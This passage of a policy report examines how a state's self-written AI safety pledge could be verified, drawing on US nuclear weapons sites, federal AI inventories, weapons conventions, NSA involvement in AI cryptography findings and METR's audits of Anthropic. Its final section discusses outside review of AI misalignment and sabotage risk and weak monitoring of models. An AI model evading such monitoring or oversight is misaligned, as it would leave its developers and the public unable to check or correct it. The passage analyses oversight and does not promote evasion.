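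The clean-air result is fragile too. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, instead of only power plants and hospitals, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

Wallsten and Kosec also found fewer violations under what they call benchmark competition, where customers or regulators could compare a utility with others. This may be their more useful result for a treaty. Norland's procedural record would be easy to compare with its neighbours', but its self-written pledge would not.

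All of these public bodies also had a regulator above them, so the studies cannot show what happens without one. A gap of about one percentage point suggests that public ownership by itself does little harm when there is an enforcer. If so, the missing enforcer would matter more for Norland than its laboratory being public. Most of the public bodies were also local, and local bodies cannot declare their equipment a military secret as a national government can. Towns, counties and other local bodies owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, and the federal government owned only 15.

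### Nuclear weapons sites

The federal government used its power to declare its nuclear weapons plants secret. From the 1940s, contractors made bomb materials for the government at sites across the country. The Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy, owned the plants, ordered the weapons and judged whether the work was safe.

Percival (1993) reports in *Overcoming Interpretive Formalism* that in 1986 the US government revealed it had deliberately concealed radioactive pollution of air and water from its Hanford site, in Washington State, between 1944 and 1971. Some of the releases were deliberate. In December 1949 Hanford let radioactive iodine drift over nearby towns and farms so that the Air Force could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants. A uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, released more than 300,000 pounds of uranium particles into the air over 35 years.

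Congress had meant environmental law to cover such places. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, federal facilities had to meet pollution "requirements" like anyone else. But under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent, and American courts read that consent narrowly. Kentucky demanded that the Army, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Tennessee Valley Authority apply for permits, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that "requirements" did not clearly include permits. Congress changed the wording to "all" requirements the following year. The federal agencies were arguing over words Congress had written, much as OpenAI now argues over words it wrote itself.

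Ohio sued the Department of Energy over Fernald in 1986. The two sides settled most of the case, but not whether Ohio could fine the department for past violations of a water pollution law and a hazardous waste law. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Ohio could not. The Court distinguished punitive fines, which punish past violations, from coercive fines, which a judge uses to make a polluter obey an order. The department accepted that it could owe coercive fines. Justice David Souter conceded that an agency might break the law where the prospect of a punitive fine would have deterred it, but thought that coercive fines could still make it comply afterwards. The department could therefore pollute without risking a fine from Ohio until a court issued an order.

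The EPA could do little to fill this gap. The Justice Department maintained that one part of the executive branch could not constitutionally sue another, so the EPA mostly had to rely on persuasion. Percival notes that the Department of Energy agreed in 1991 to pay $100,000 for breaking a clean-up agreement, but the department had about $20 billion to spend.

Prosecutors had more success with a contractor. In June 1989 FBI agents raided the Rocky Flats plutonium plant near Denver. Rockwell, which had operated the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The Department of Energy, which owned the plant, paid no fine. Members of the grand jury complained that they had wanted to indict employees of both Rockwell and the department, but the US Attorney had overruled them. The grand jury also concluded that Rockwell had conspired with department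 officials to hide its crimes behind the department's immunity.

Congress responded to the Ohio decision in less than six months, passing the *Federal Facility Compliance Act* in October 1992. The Act lets US states fine federal facilities for past violations of hazardous-waste law, but it did not change the Court's ruling on water pollution.

The act also set up a procedure that looks rather like a hybrid treaty with an enforcer added. It applied to "mixed" waste, which is both hazardous and radioactive, and worked like this:

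1. The Department of Energy listed the mixed waste at each site and the available ways of treating it.
2. It wrote its own plan for each site, with a schedule for treating the waste, or for developing a treatment if none existed.
3. The US state concerned had six months to approve, change or reject the plan. The EPA took this role if the state lacked the necessary powers.
4. The state or the EPA then issued an order that bound the department to the approved plan.

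The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress. In *Nuclear Waste* (1994), GAO warned that a department could be fined up to $25,000 a day for each violation if it did not have approved plans and orders by October 1995.

Enforceable schedules did not stop the department from falling behind. By 2019 it was cleaning up 16 sites under 72 agreements, including orders under this act and others. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2019), which examined four sites closely, found that officials renegotiated deadlines before missing them and did not have to keep a record of the original dates. Congress received the latest dates but was not shown how often the department had moved them. In 2021 the department told its sites to record original dates as well, but in June 2025 GAO still listed as open its recommendation that the department report both dates to Congress every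 year. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) finds that the department's cost and schedule information still needs to be more accurate. A treaty that allowed Norland to revise its pledge would therefore need somebody other than Norland to keep the old versions.

Presidents also kept the power to exempt federal sites from the hazardous-waste law in the "paramount interest" of the United States. In 1995, President Clinton used it to exempt a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, from any duty to disclose classified information about its waste. Former workers said that burning toxic waste there had made them ill, but their lawsuits failed.

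The weapons sites show that a government can accept an outside enforcer even for military work. But this took 22 years from the Clean Air Act, and it required both a legislature that could overrule the agencies and US states that had their own lawyers. The timing also helped, because Congress passed the 1992 act ten months after the Soviet Union dissolved, when the United States no longer needed many new warheads. Norland would probably find such a law harder to accept during an AI arms race.

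### Governments reporting on their own AI

A presidential order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, and Congress made this requirement law in 2022. Publishing an inventory is the sort of procedural duty that a hybrid treaty would create, although the inventories are not safety pledges. Agencies, like treaty parties, face no fine for failing to comply.

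For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) looked for the inventories in late 2022. Nearly half of the agencies had published none, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The researchers also listed 45 actions required by two presidential orders and a statute on AI, and could verify fewer than 40% of them. They relied on public documents, so agencies may have done more than those documents show. They attribute the failures mostly to a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. These problems are easier to fix than a wish to hide something would be.

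GAO then checked the inventories that 20 agencies had prepared for 2022. Five were comprehensive, and the other 15 had missing or inaccurate data. Two agencies had listed tools that they later decided were not AI.

The latest inventory, published in April 2026, covers 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses from 56 agencies. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* shows that some of the increase came from fuller reporting. NASA, for example, went from 18 uses to 425 but told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. By that account, its previous inventory had omitted hundreds of research projects.

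The inventory also affects which safeguards an agency must adopt. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring their "high-impact" uses into line with minimum risk-management practices or stop them. They can grant waivers, but *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), tells them to report these. FedScoop found that several agencies edited their inventories around the deadline and some removed the high-impact label. Agencies also reported deciding that 110 uses were not high-impact, although the rules presume they are. Many explained that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called this definition "extremely narrow".

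Some of these decisions may be reasonable. But an agency that interprets "principal basis" and then decides whether its own tool meets the test is in the same position as OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so this problem is not limited to companies.

Agencies vary greatly in how well they report their AI use. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, about two months late, although it had used AI since at least 2021, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Six months later, its inspector general was still asking it to classify high-impact uses better, as Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The Department of Homeland Security did better, as GAO found the required information in the department's January 2026 inventory. However, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information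 in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the entries contain little information about how well the department's immigration-enforcement tools perform.

The large AI developers have a better record of publishing their frameworks than the agencies have of publishing their AI inventories, but the comparison is unfair because the agencies include small offices with few technical staff. The agencies also improved without any fines. FedScoop reported that more large agencies with known uses of AI had published inventories after an early version of the Stanford research appeared. It is hard to separate the effect of the embarrassment the research caused from the effects of a new statute and clearer instructions, but either way governments can learn to publish on time.

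However, the inventories leave out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, the parts of government most like Norland's laboratory. Members of Congress can struggle to learn what happens there. In October 2026 the senior minority members of two House committees had to ask for a closed briefing on how the administration uses AI to inform military operations (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They asked about vendor contracts, cybersecurity and whether officials keep the relevant records.

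Civilian agencies can obstruct a reviewer too. GAO tried to check whether six agencies had protected their data when they gave access to DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting office. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that agencies withheld records GAO needed and that two challenged its authority to investigate. GAO works for Congress, which funds these agencies, so a foreign review panel could expect even less cooperation.

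Britain was also slow to disclose how its public bodies use algorithms. In 2021 it introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools and how those tools affect decisions. In February 2024 it made the records mandatory for central government departments, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 online in January 2025. The requirement is government policy, has no statutory penalty, and lets departments withhold material on grounds such as national security. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted that the public sector had not taken this kind of transparency seriously enough.

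### Who holds the capability

The implications for Norland depend on who runs its most capable models. If Norland's AI company runs them, Norland can keep its pledge by regulating the company. For example, it could pass a law requiring the national AI institute's safeguard tests and fine the company for skipping one.

Foreign governments could then check the pledge by reading what the company publishes. They could compare a model's release date with the date of the institute's test, look for the promised safeguards in the company's safety framework, and try the released model themselves. Evidence about companies is most useful here because it no longer depends on an analogy between companies and states. If OpenAI releases models without publishing the risk tiers in its framework, that is direct evidence about whether California is enforcing its law. Norland's neighbours would still learn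 little from a vague framework.

This is the usual situation in 2026. The strongest known models belong to companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and no government has announced a model of its own that matches them. Governments also own a shrinking share of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that companies' share of the computing power in identifiable AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

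Some public institutions train large models. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold in SB 53.

These figures cover only what outsiders can see, so they would omit a secret programme. A government would struggle to hide the data centre needed to train a frontier model from scratch, but it would not need one if it could obtain a copy of a company's model. A government can therefore control more models than it owns. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations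 to assist the state's intelligence work, which gives the government a claim on private developers' help even if it does not own their models.

A state can also own part of a company. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with a safety framework, has investors including Microsoft and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Its chairman has been Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. If G42 broke its framework, an Emirati regulator would have to act against a company chaired by one of the country's most powerful officials. Konisky and Teodoro's reasons for expecting leniency would apply strongly, even though G42 is legally a company.

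The evidence from companies is weakest for Norland's defence laboratory, where the state writes the pledge, operates the model and decides whether it has complied. No company document describes what happens inside the laboratory. Even if the laboratory bought its model, the developer's published tests may not apply to the version in use, because the laboratory could have retrained it or removed its safeguards. The nearest precedent is the Hanford nuclear site, where the government held the same three roles and hid its radioactive releases for decades.

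A state can separate the roles without letting foreigners in. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose staff can enter the weapons plants and read classified records. The board can recommend changes but cannot fine the Department of Energy or close a plant. The Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject each recommendation, though the board keeps classified ones secret. Norland could set up a similar board for its laboratory, and a treaty could require Norland to publish how often the laboratory rejected the board's advice. Other states would still have to trust that Norland had appointed people willing to criticise it.

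## Declarations by states where national security is involved

A domestic oversight board would help Norland's neighbours only if Norland first declared that it had a laboratory to oversee. Framework laws let companies withhold some information for security reasons, and AI treaties let states do the same, but the two exemptions differ considerably in what they cover.

### Redacting a document and leaving out an activity

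SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents on commercial and security grounds. The redaction clause, as AGORA reproduces it, does not expressly let California demand the redacted passages, but the developer must keep them and the Attorney General can issue subpoenas. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have expressly required developers to show officials the unredacted version on request, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary written before the governor negotiated changes.

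Developers also send California some information that the public never sees. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made them publish their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. After opponents objected, legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

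Security exemptions for states usually go further, because they remove the whole activity from the law. *Article 2* of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Because of the word "exclusively", a system sold to both armies and hospitals is still covered when a hospital uses it. One reason the legislators give for the exclusion, in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), is that international law already governs defence.

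The main international treaty on AI also leaves out defence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that its founding statute puts national defence outside its remit. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. The Council adds that these activities must still comply with human-rights law, and that ordinary policing is covered unless national security is at stake. Even so, Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the provision a "blanket exemption".

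SB 53's exception for lawful federal activity leaves a similar gap. The Assembly committee lists it among the amendments that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. A developer that supplies the Pentagon must still publish a framework, but the framework need not cover dangers from what the Pentagon lawfully does with the model.

| Provision | What it lets a party keep back | Must a full document exist? |
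|---|---|---|
| SB 53, redactions | Passages in published documents | Yes, for five years |
| SB 53, internal use | Risk summaries, from the public only | Yes, and the state holds it |
| SB 53, federal activity | Risks from lawful federal activity | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems used exclusively for defence or national security | No |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | National defence, and national security if the party chooses | No |

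The last column matters most for a treaty. Suppose Norland publishes a pledge about its defence laboratory with half the lines blacked out. Its neighbours learn that the laboratory trains models and has rules for them, and they can ask why Norland removed so much. A judge or a trusted inspector could compare the published version with the full one. If Norland instead limits its pledge to companies, nobody has to write anything about the laboratory. Officials then have nothing to leak, a later government has nothing to publish, and Norland has made no statement about the laboratory that could be false.

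Security officials have a serious argument for exclusion, because the existence of a programme is sometimes itself secret. In the 1970s the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Releasing even a fully redacted page would have confirmed that the records existed. This argument would justify excluding a laboratory that nobody knows about, but it is much weaker once a government has announced the laboratory and begun recruiting for it.

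The limits of national security are also hard to define. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU privacy law still applied when governments ordered telecom companies to retain customers' data for national security. A post on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, discusses the possibility that a future ruling will bring the AI Act's exclusion into line with such cases. It also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers. A government that uses the same face-recognition system for both has an incentive to label its use as national security, so that the Act doesn't apply.

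One part of the Council of Europe convention does resemble a hybrid treaty. Each party must formally declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing, and it may amend this declaration at any time. Governments have therefore already accepted a binding duty to describe a self-chosen approach to AI, though only for private companies and not for their armed forces.

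### Biological weapons reports

States have more experience of declaring dangerous biology than dangerous AI. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly reports instead, known as confidence-building measures. The forms ask each state to describe:

- its highest-containment laboratories and its biological defence programme;
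- unusual outbreaks of disease;
- relevant laws, and whether it encourages scientists to publish their results;
- any offensive or defensive weapons research since 1946;
- its vaccine factories.

This is close to the reporting duty in a hybrid treaty, because a state describes its own sensitive work and faces no penalty for not reporting. The number of reports in a single year took more than 35 years to reach 100. CBW Events (2025), which follows the treaty's meetings, counted 106 reports in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 in 2025 at the time of its count. The treaty had 189 parties by May 2025, according to the verification group VERTIC (2025), so about 60% of members reported in 2024, the highest of these years.

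Many of the missing reports would have come from small countries with no dangerous laboratories and few officials to fill in forms. The United States, Russia, China and Britain all report regularly. An AI treaty might likewise get prompt reports from the few countries that matter most. The trend also shows that participation can grow slowly without punishment.

The contents of the reports are a bigger problem. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list doubts about the reports' completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis, and restricted access to many of them. The public can read a report on the UN's portal, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*, only if the state that wrote it has agreed.

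The Soviet Union took part in the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly reports when they began in 1987, but did not disclose its own weapons programme. Around the time the convention was drawn up, it had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

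Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several of the organisation's sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that they thought made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts denied any weapons work. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, and Russia acknowledged it in that year's report. Later visits under an agreement with the United States and Britain ended within two years because the governments could not agree on access to military sites, and Russia's military biological laboratories stayed closed to visitors.

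Democracies also leave things out of their declarations. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had built a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether terrorists could build one unnoticed, and had copied a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. The government considered this work defensive and therefore legal, but critics noted that its yearly reports had not described the projects. It had also just rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because it feared exposing the secrets of its defence programme and its drug companies.

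Members of the convention are still discussing compliance and verification. A working group has a mandate to consider measures on both, possibly including legally binding ones, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). Its chair circulated a draft text in July 2025. But CBW Events notes that members were unable to hold any substantive discussion at their annual meetings in 2023 and 2024.

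### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines declarations with inspection. A new member must declare its weapons and factories within 30 days, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check them. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under the OPCW's supervision.

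Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and while the United States was threatening air strikes. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had taken the most dangerous of them out of the country by the following June, while the civil war continued.

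Syria's declaration was incomplete. In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to examine it, and over roughly the next seven years Syria amended it 17 times. Some amendments followed laboratory tests, which found traces of undeclared nerve agents in inspectors' samples. Inspectors also concluded that Syria had made or loaded nerve agents at a plant it had described as never used. The team formally raised 26 problems with the declaration, and 19 remained unresolved when Assad fell in December 2024. From 2021 Syria also obstructed the team by refusing a visa to one of its experts, which delayed a planned round of talks for many months.

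UN and OPCW investigators found Assad's forces responsible for several chemical attacks, including a 2017 sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. In April 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The suspension probably mattered little to a government that was willing to use sarin and had Russia to veto sanctions at the Security Council.

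The situation has improved since Assad's fall. The new government promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams returned in March 2025 to begin visiting sites that Assad had never declared. The organisation estimated that year that more than 100 additional sites might have been part of the programme. Syria was still working with inspectors on a full declaration twelve years after submitting its first.

Muammar Gaddafi's government declared Libya's chemical weapons in 2004, and the government that replaced it found and declared more in 2011. In all three countries, the fullest account came only after the leadership had changed. If a treaty relied on such a change, the truth about Norland's laboratory would emerge far too late. But chemical inspectors discovered much of what was wrong with Syria's declaration while Assad was still in power, because they could take samples. Nobody could do this under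 the biological convention, so a false report could stand until someone defected.

The inspectors' access also depended on outside pressure. Assad joined the convention under threat of attack, and a Security Council resolution then required him to let inspectors in. A nuclear-armed state with a veto would face neither form of pressure. Russia, for example, announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Britain says Russia used an undeclared nerve agent in Salisbury the following year, which Russia denies.

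### Managed access

Governments often argue that outsiders cannot inspect a secret site without learning its secrets. The main reply is managed access, a set of rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention that lets inspectors look for banned weapons while the host hides everything else. Britain tried this at some of its own military sites in the late 1980s, before the convention was finished.

Under these rules, the host can cover equipment, remove papers and switch off computers. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, and it may not use managed access to conceal a violation. Norland could adapt the main techniques to its defence laboratory roughly as follows.

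| At a chemical site | At Norland's laboratory |
|---|---|
| The host covers secret equipment | Inspectors question a model from a terminal but never see its weights |
| Inspectors test samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals | The laboratory runs agreed tests and releases only "pass" or "fail" |
| Inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter | Inspectors choose at random which training records to check |
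| Only certain inspectors enter the most sensitive rooms | One approved inspector reads the full incident log |

Some AI promises suit this treatment well. If Norland has promised that its national AI institute will test each model before soldiers use it, an inspector can check this without knowing what the model is for. She needs only the dates of the test and of the first use, and some assurance that the records are genuine.

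Promises about what a model can do are harder to verify. A shipyard being inspected for nerve gas production can cover a new submarine's secret propeller, because the inspector doesn't need to see it. At Norland's laboratory, the inspector may need to know how good the model is at breaking into computers, which is what Norland wants to hide. Rivals would learn something even from a "fail" on a dangerous-capability test. A treaty could reduce this difficulty by having inspectors check whether safeguards exist and work, without measuring the model's capabilities.

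Software is also easier to move than a chemical plant. Nerve agents leave traces that can survive cleaning, as they did in Syria, but the laboratory could show inspectors one model and keep another on a different network. Inspectors would have to establish which computers trained the model they tested and whether officers use that same model. Without good records of the computing involved, managed access might only give false comfort.

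The chemical inspectors' experience is encouraging for commercial sites, since they have carried out thousands of routine inspections at chemical plants, whose owners also have trade secrets. There is less evidence about military secrets. The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. When Congress put the convention into US law, it also allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Managed access therefore addresses the technical part of the secrecy objection better than the political part, because Norland could accept that inspectors can protect its secrets and still refuse to let them in.

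### Military AI pledges

The promises states have made so far about military AI are all non-binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and almost 60 states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Endorsers say they will review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. They also promise to publish appropriate information about how they are doing this.

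The declaration sets no common format or deadline for that information, names no reviewer, and lets each government decide what is "appropriate", which makes follow-through difficult to judge. The endorsers met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups. Britain, an endorser, published detailed instructions later that year on how its armed forces should develop and use AI, but it had adopted its own principles for military AI before the declaration existed. In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the Pentagon's main office for overseeing weapons testing by about half. The cut was not aimed at AI, and the armed services still do their own tests, but it is in some tension with a promise of rigorous testing.

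A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost the support of the United States and China. Both countries backed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, which about 60 states supported. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

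The principles included human responsibility for AI weapons and the sharing of information about national oversight, so far as security allows. The two countries faced few consequences for refusing. The American refusal may have had more to do with the Trump administration's general dislike of such statements than with any particular principle, as it had also declined to sign the declaration of a civilian AI summit in Paris a year earlier. Still, the text was non-binding and had a security exemption, so governments worried about secrecy had little to fear from it. It left states almost as much freedom in the military field as a hybrid treaty would, but the two leading AI powers still did not join.

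### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The division between open companies and secretive states is also becoming less clear. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

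The two companies did not mention a pause in their research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency. Anthropic's pause reportedly began in October and Google's in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency the first look at important findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed.

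The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said its work with the companies was helping them defend themselves against foreign spies. The response does not directly contradict the reports, because an agency could ask for a pause in one kind of research and still believe it was not slowing technology in general.

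Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a method for breaking common encryption would help criminals before anyone could replace that encryption. The companies did tell the public that the weaknesses exist, that the US government's new quantum-resistant standards do not share them, and that organisations should switch to those standards quickly. This is a reasonable example of how a party can declare a dangerous capability without revealing the method behind it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the same work.

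SB 53 probably gives California little claim to these findings. A mathematical discovery in a laboratory has injured nobody, so it is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident. If one of the companies later releases a model with the same abilities, the company must publish a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment it made under its framework, but it can redact the relevant part for national security. The Attorney General could normally demand the full text, but if the federal government had classified it, California might be unable to see it. The redaction would then work much like an exclusion. American nuclear law provides a precedent, since information about designing nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment a private citizen thinks of it.

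VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is accurate, some American developers already answer to a reviewer that can see non-public evidence and has power over releases, which might make their models safer. But a reader of their published frameworks would not learn what the reviewer found or whether it had intervened.

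Norland could do the same with its AI company. Once its security agency claimed the right to see sensitive results first, other governments could no longer rely on the company's published tests to check Norland's pledge, because they would see only what the agency released. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers already fear that the United States will classify their work and forbid them to read it. A treaty's foreign reviewers would have an even weaker claim to see Norland's results.

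## Outside audits of companies and of states

No law now in force in the United States requires AI developers to undergo independent audits, while governments have let foreign officials check their nuclear reactors since the 1960s and their airline regulators since the 1990s. People who doubt that evidence about AI companies applies to states often argue that companies have outside auditors and states do not, which for AI is close to backwards.

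### What the law requires of AI companies

Of the three American framework laws, only Illinois's requires independent audits. The audits do not start until 2028, so nobody can yet say how well they work.

The EU's Code goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model sold in Europe, either itself or through experts it appoints, even if the developer did not choose to be audited.

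Most other audits are voluntary. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Even a strict law would face a shortage of audit methods and assessors. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that included third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concluded in a clause-by-clause commentary that the audits rely on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. OpenAI's plan also includes a government evaluator, but the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The institute suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers.

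The few people who understand these companies well also tend to move between them and their overseers. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, urges California to strengthen its assessors. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

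METR's work at Anthropic is the most developed example of a voluntary audit. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, with some passages redacted from the public version. In October METR reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate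 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that the company had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could tell the public this without describing the examples. Readers of a redacted safety framework can't know whether the missing passages would reassure or alarm them.

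The reviewers were reading Anthropic's account of itself, so they could not check whether the report was true or complete. They could find a weak argument but not an incident that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback did not change their conclusions.

METR has had more access on other occasions. Anthropic supplied internal materials and written answers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and let METR interview its staff. METR has not always agreed with the company. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

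In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR much wider access. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

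METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. The public had to take more on trust in November than it had with the October reviewers, who saw less but published everything they wrote.

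METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review is valuable because an outsider applied the company's rule, whereas in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had judged for itself whether its model met the autonomy condition.

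In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because they are too imprecise to prove or disprove. A reviewer of Norland's promise to prevent "substantial" help with biological weapons would have the same difficulty.

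SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's critical findings are some evidence that it isn't too friendly, but they don't address Anthropic's power to revoke its authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

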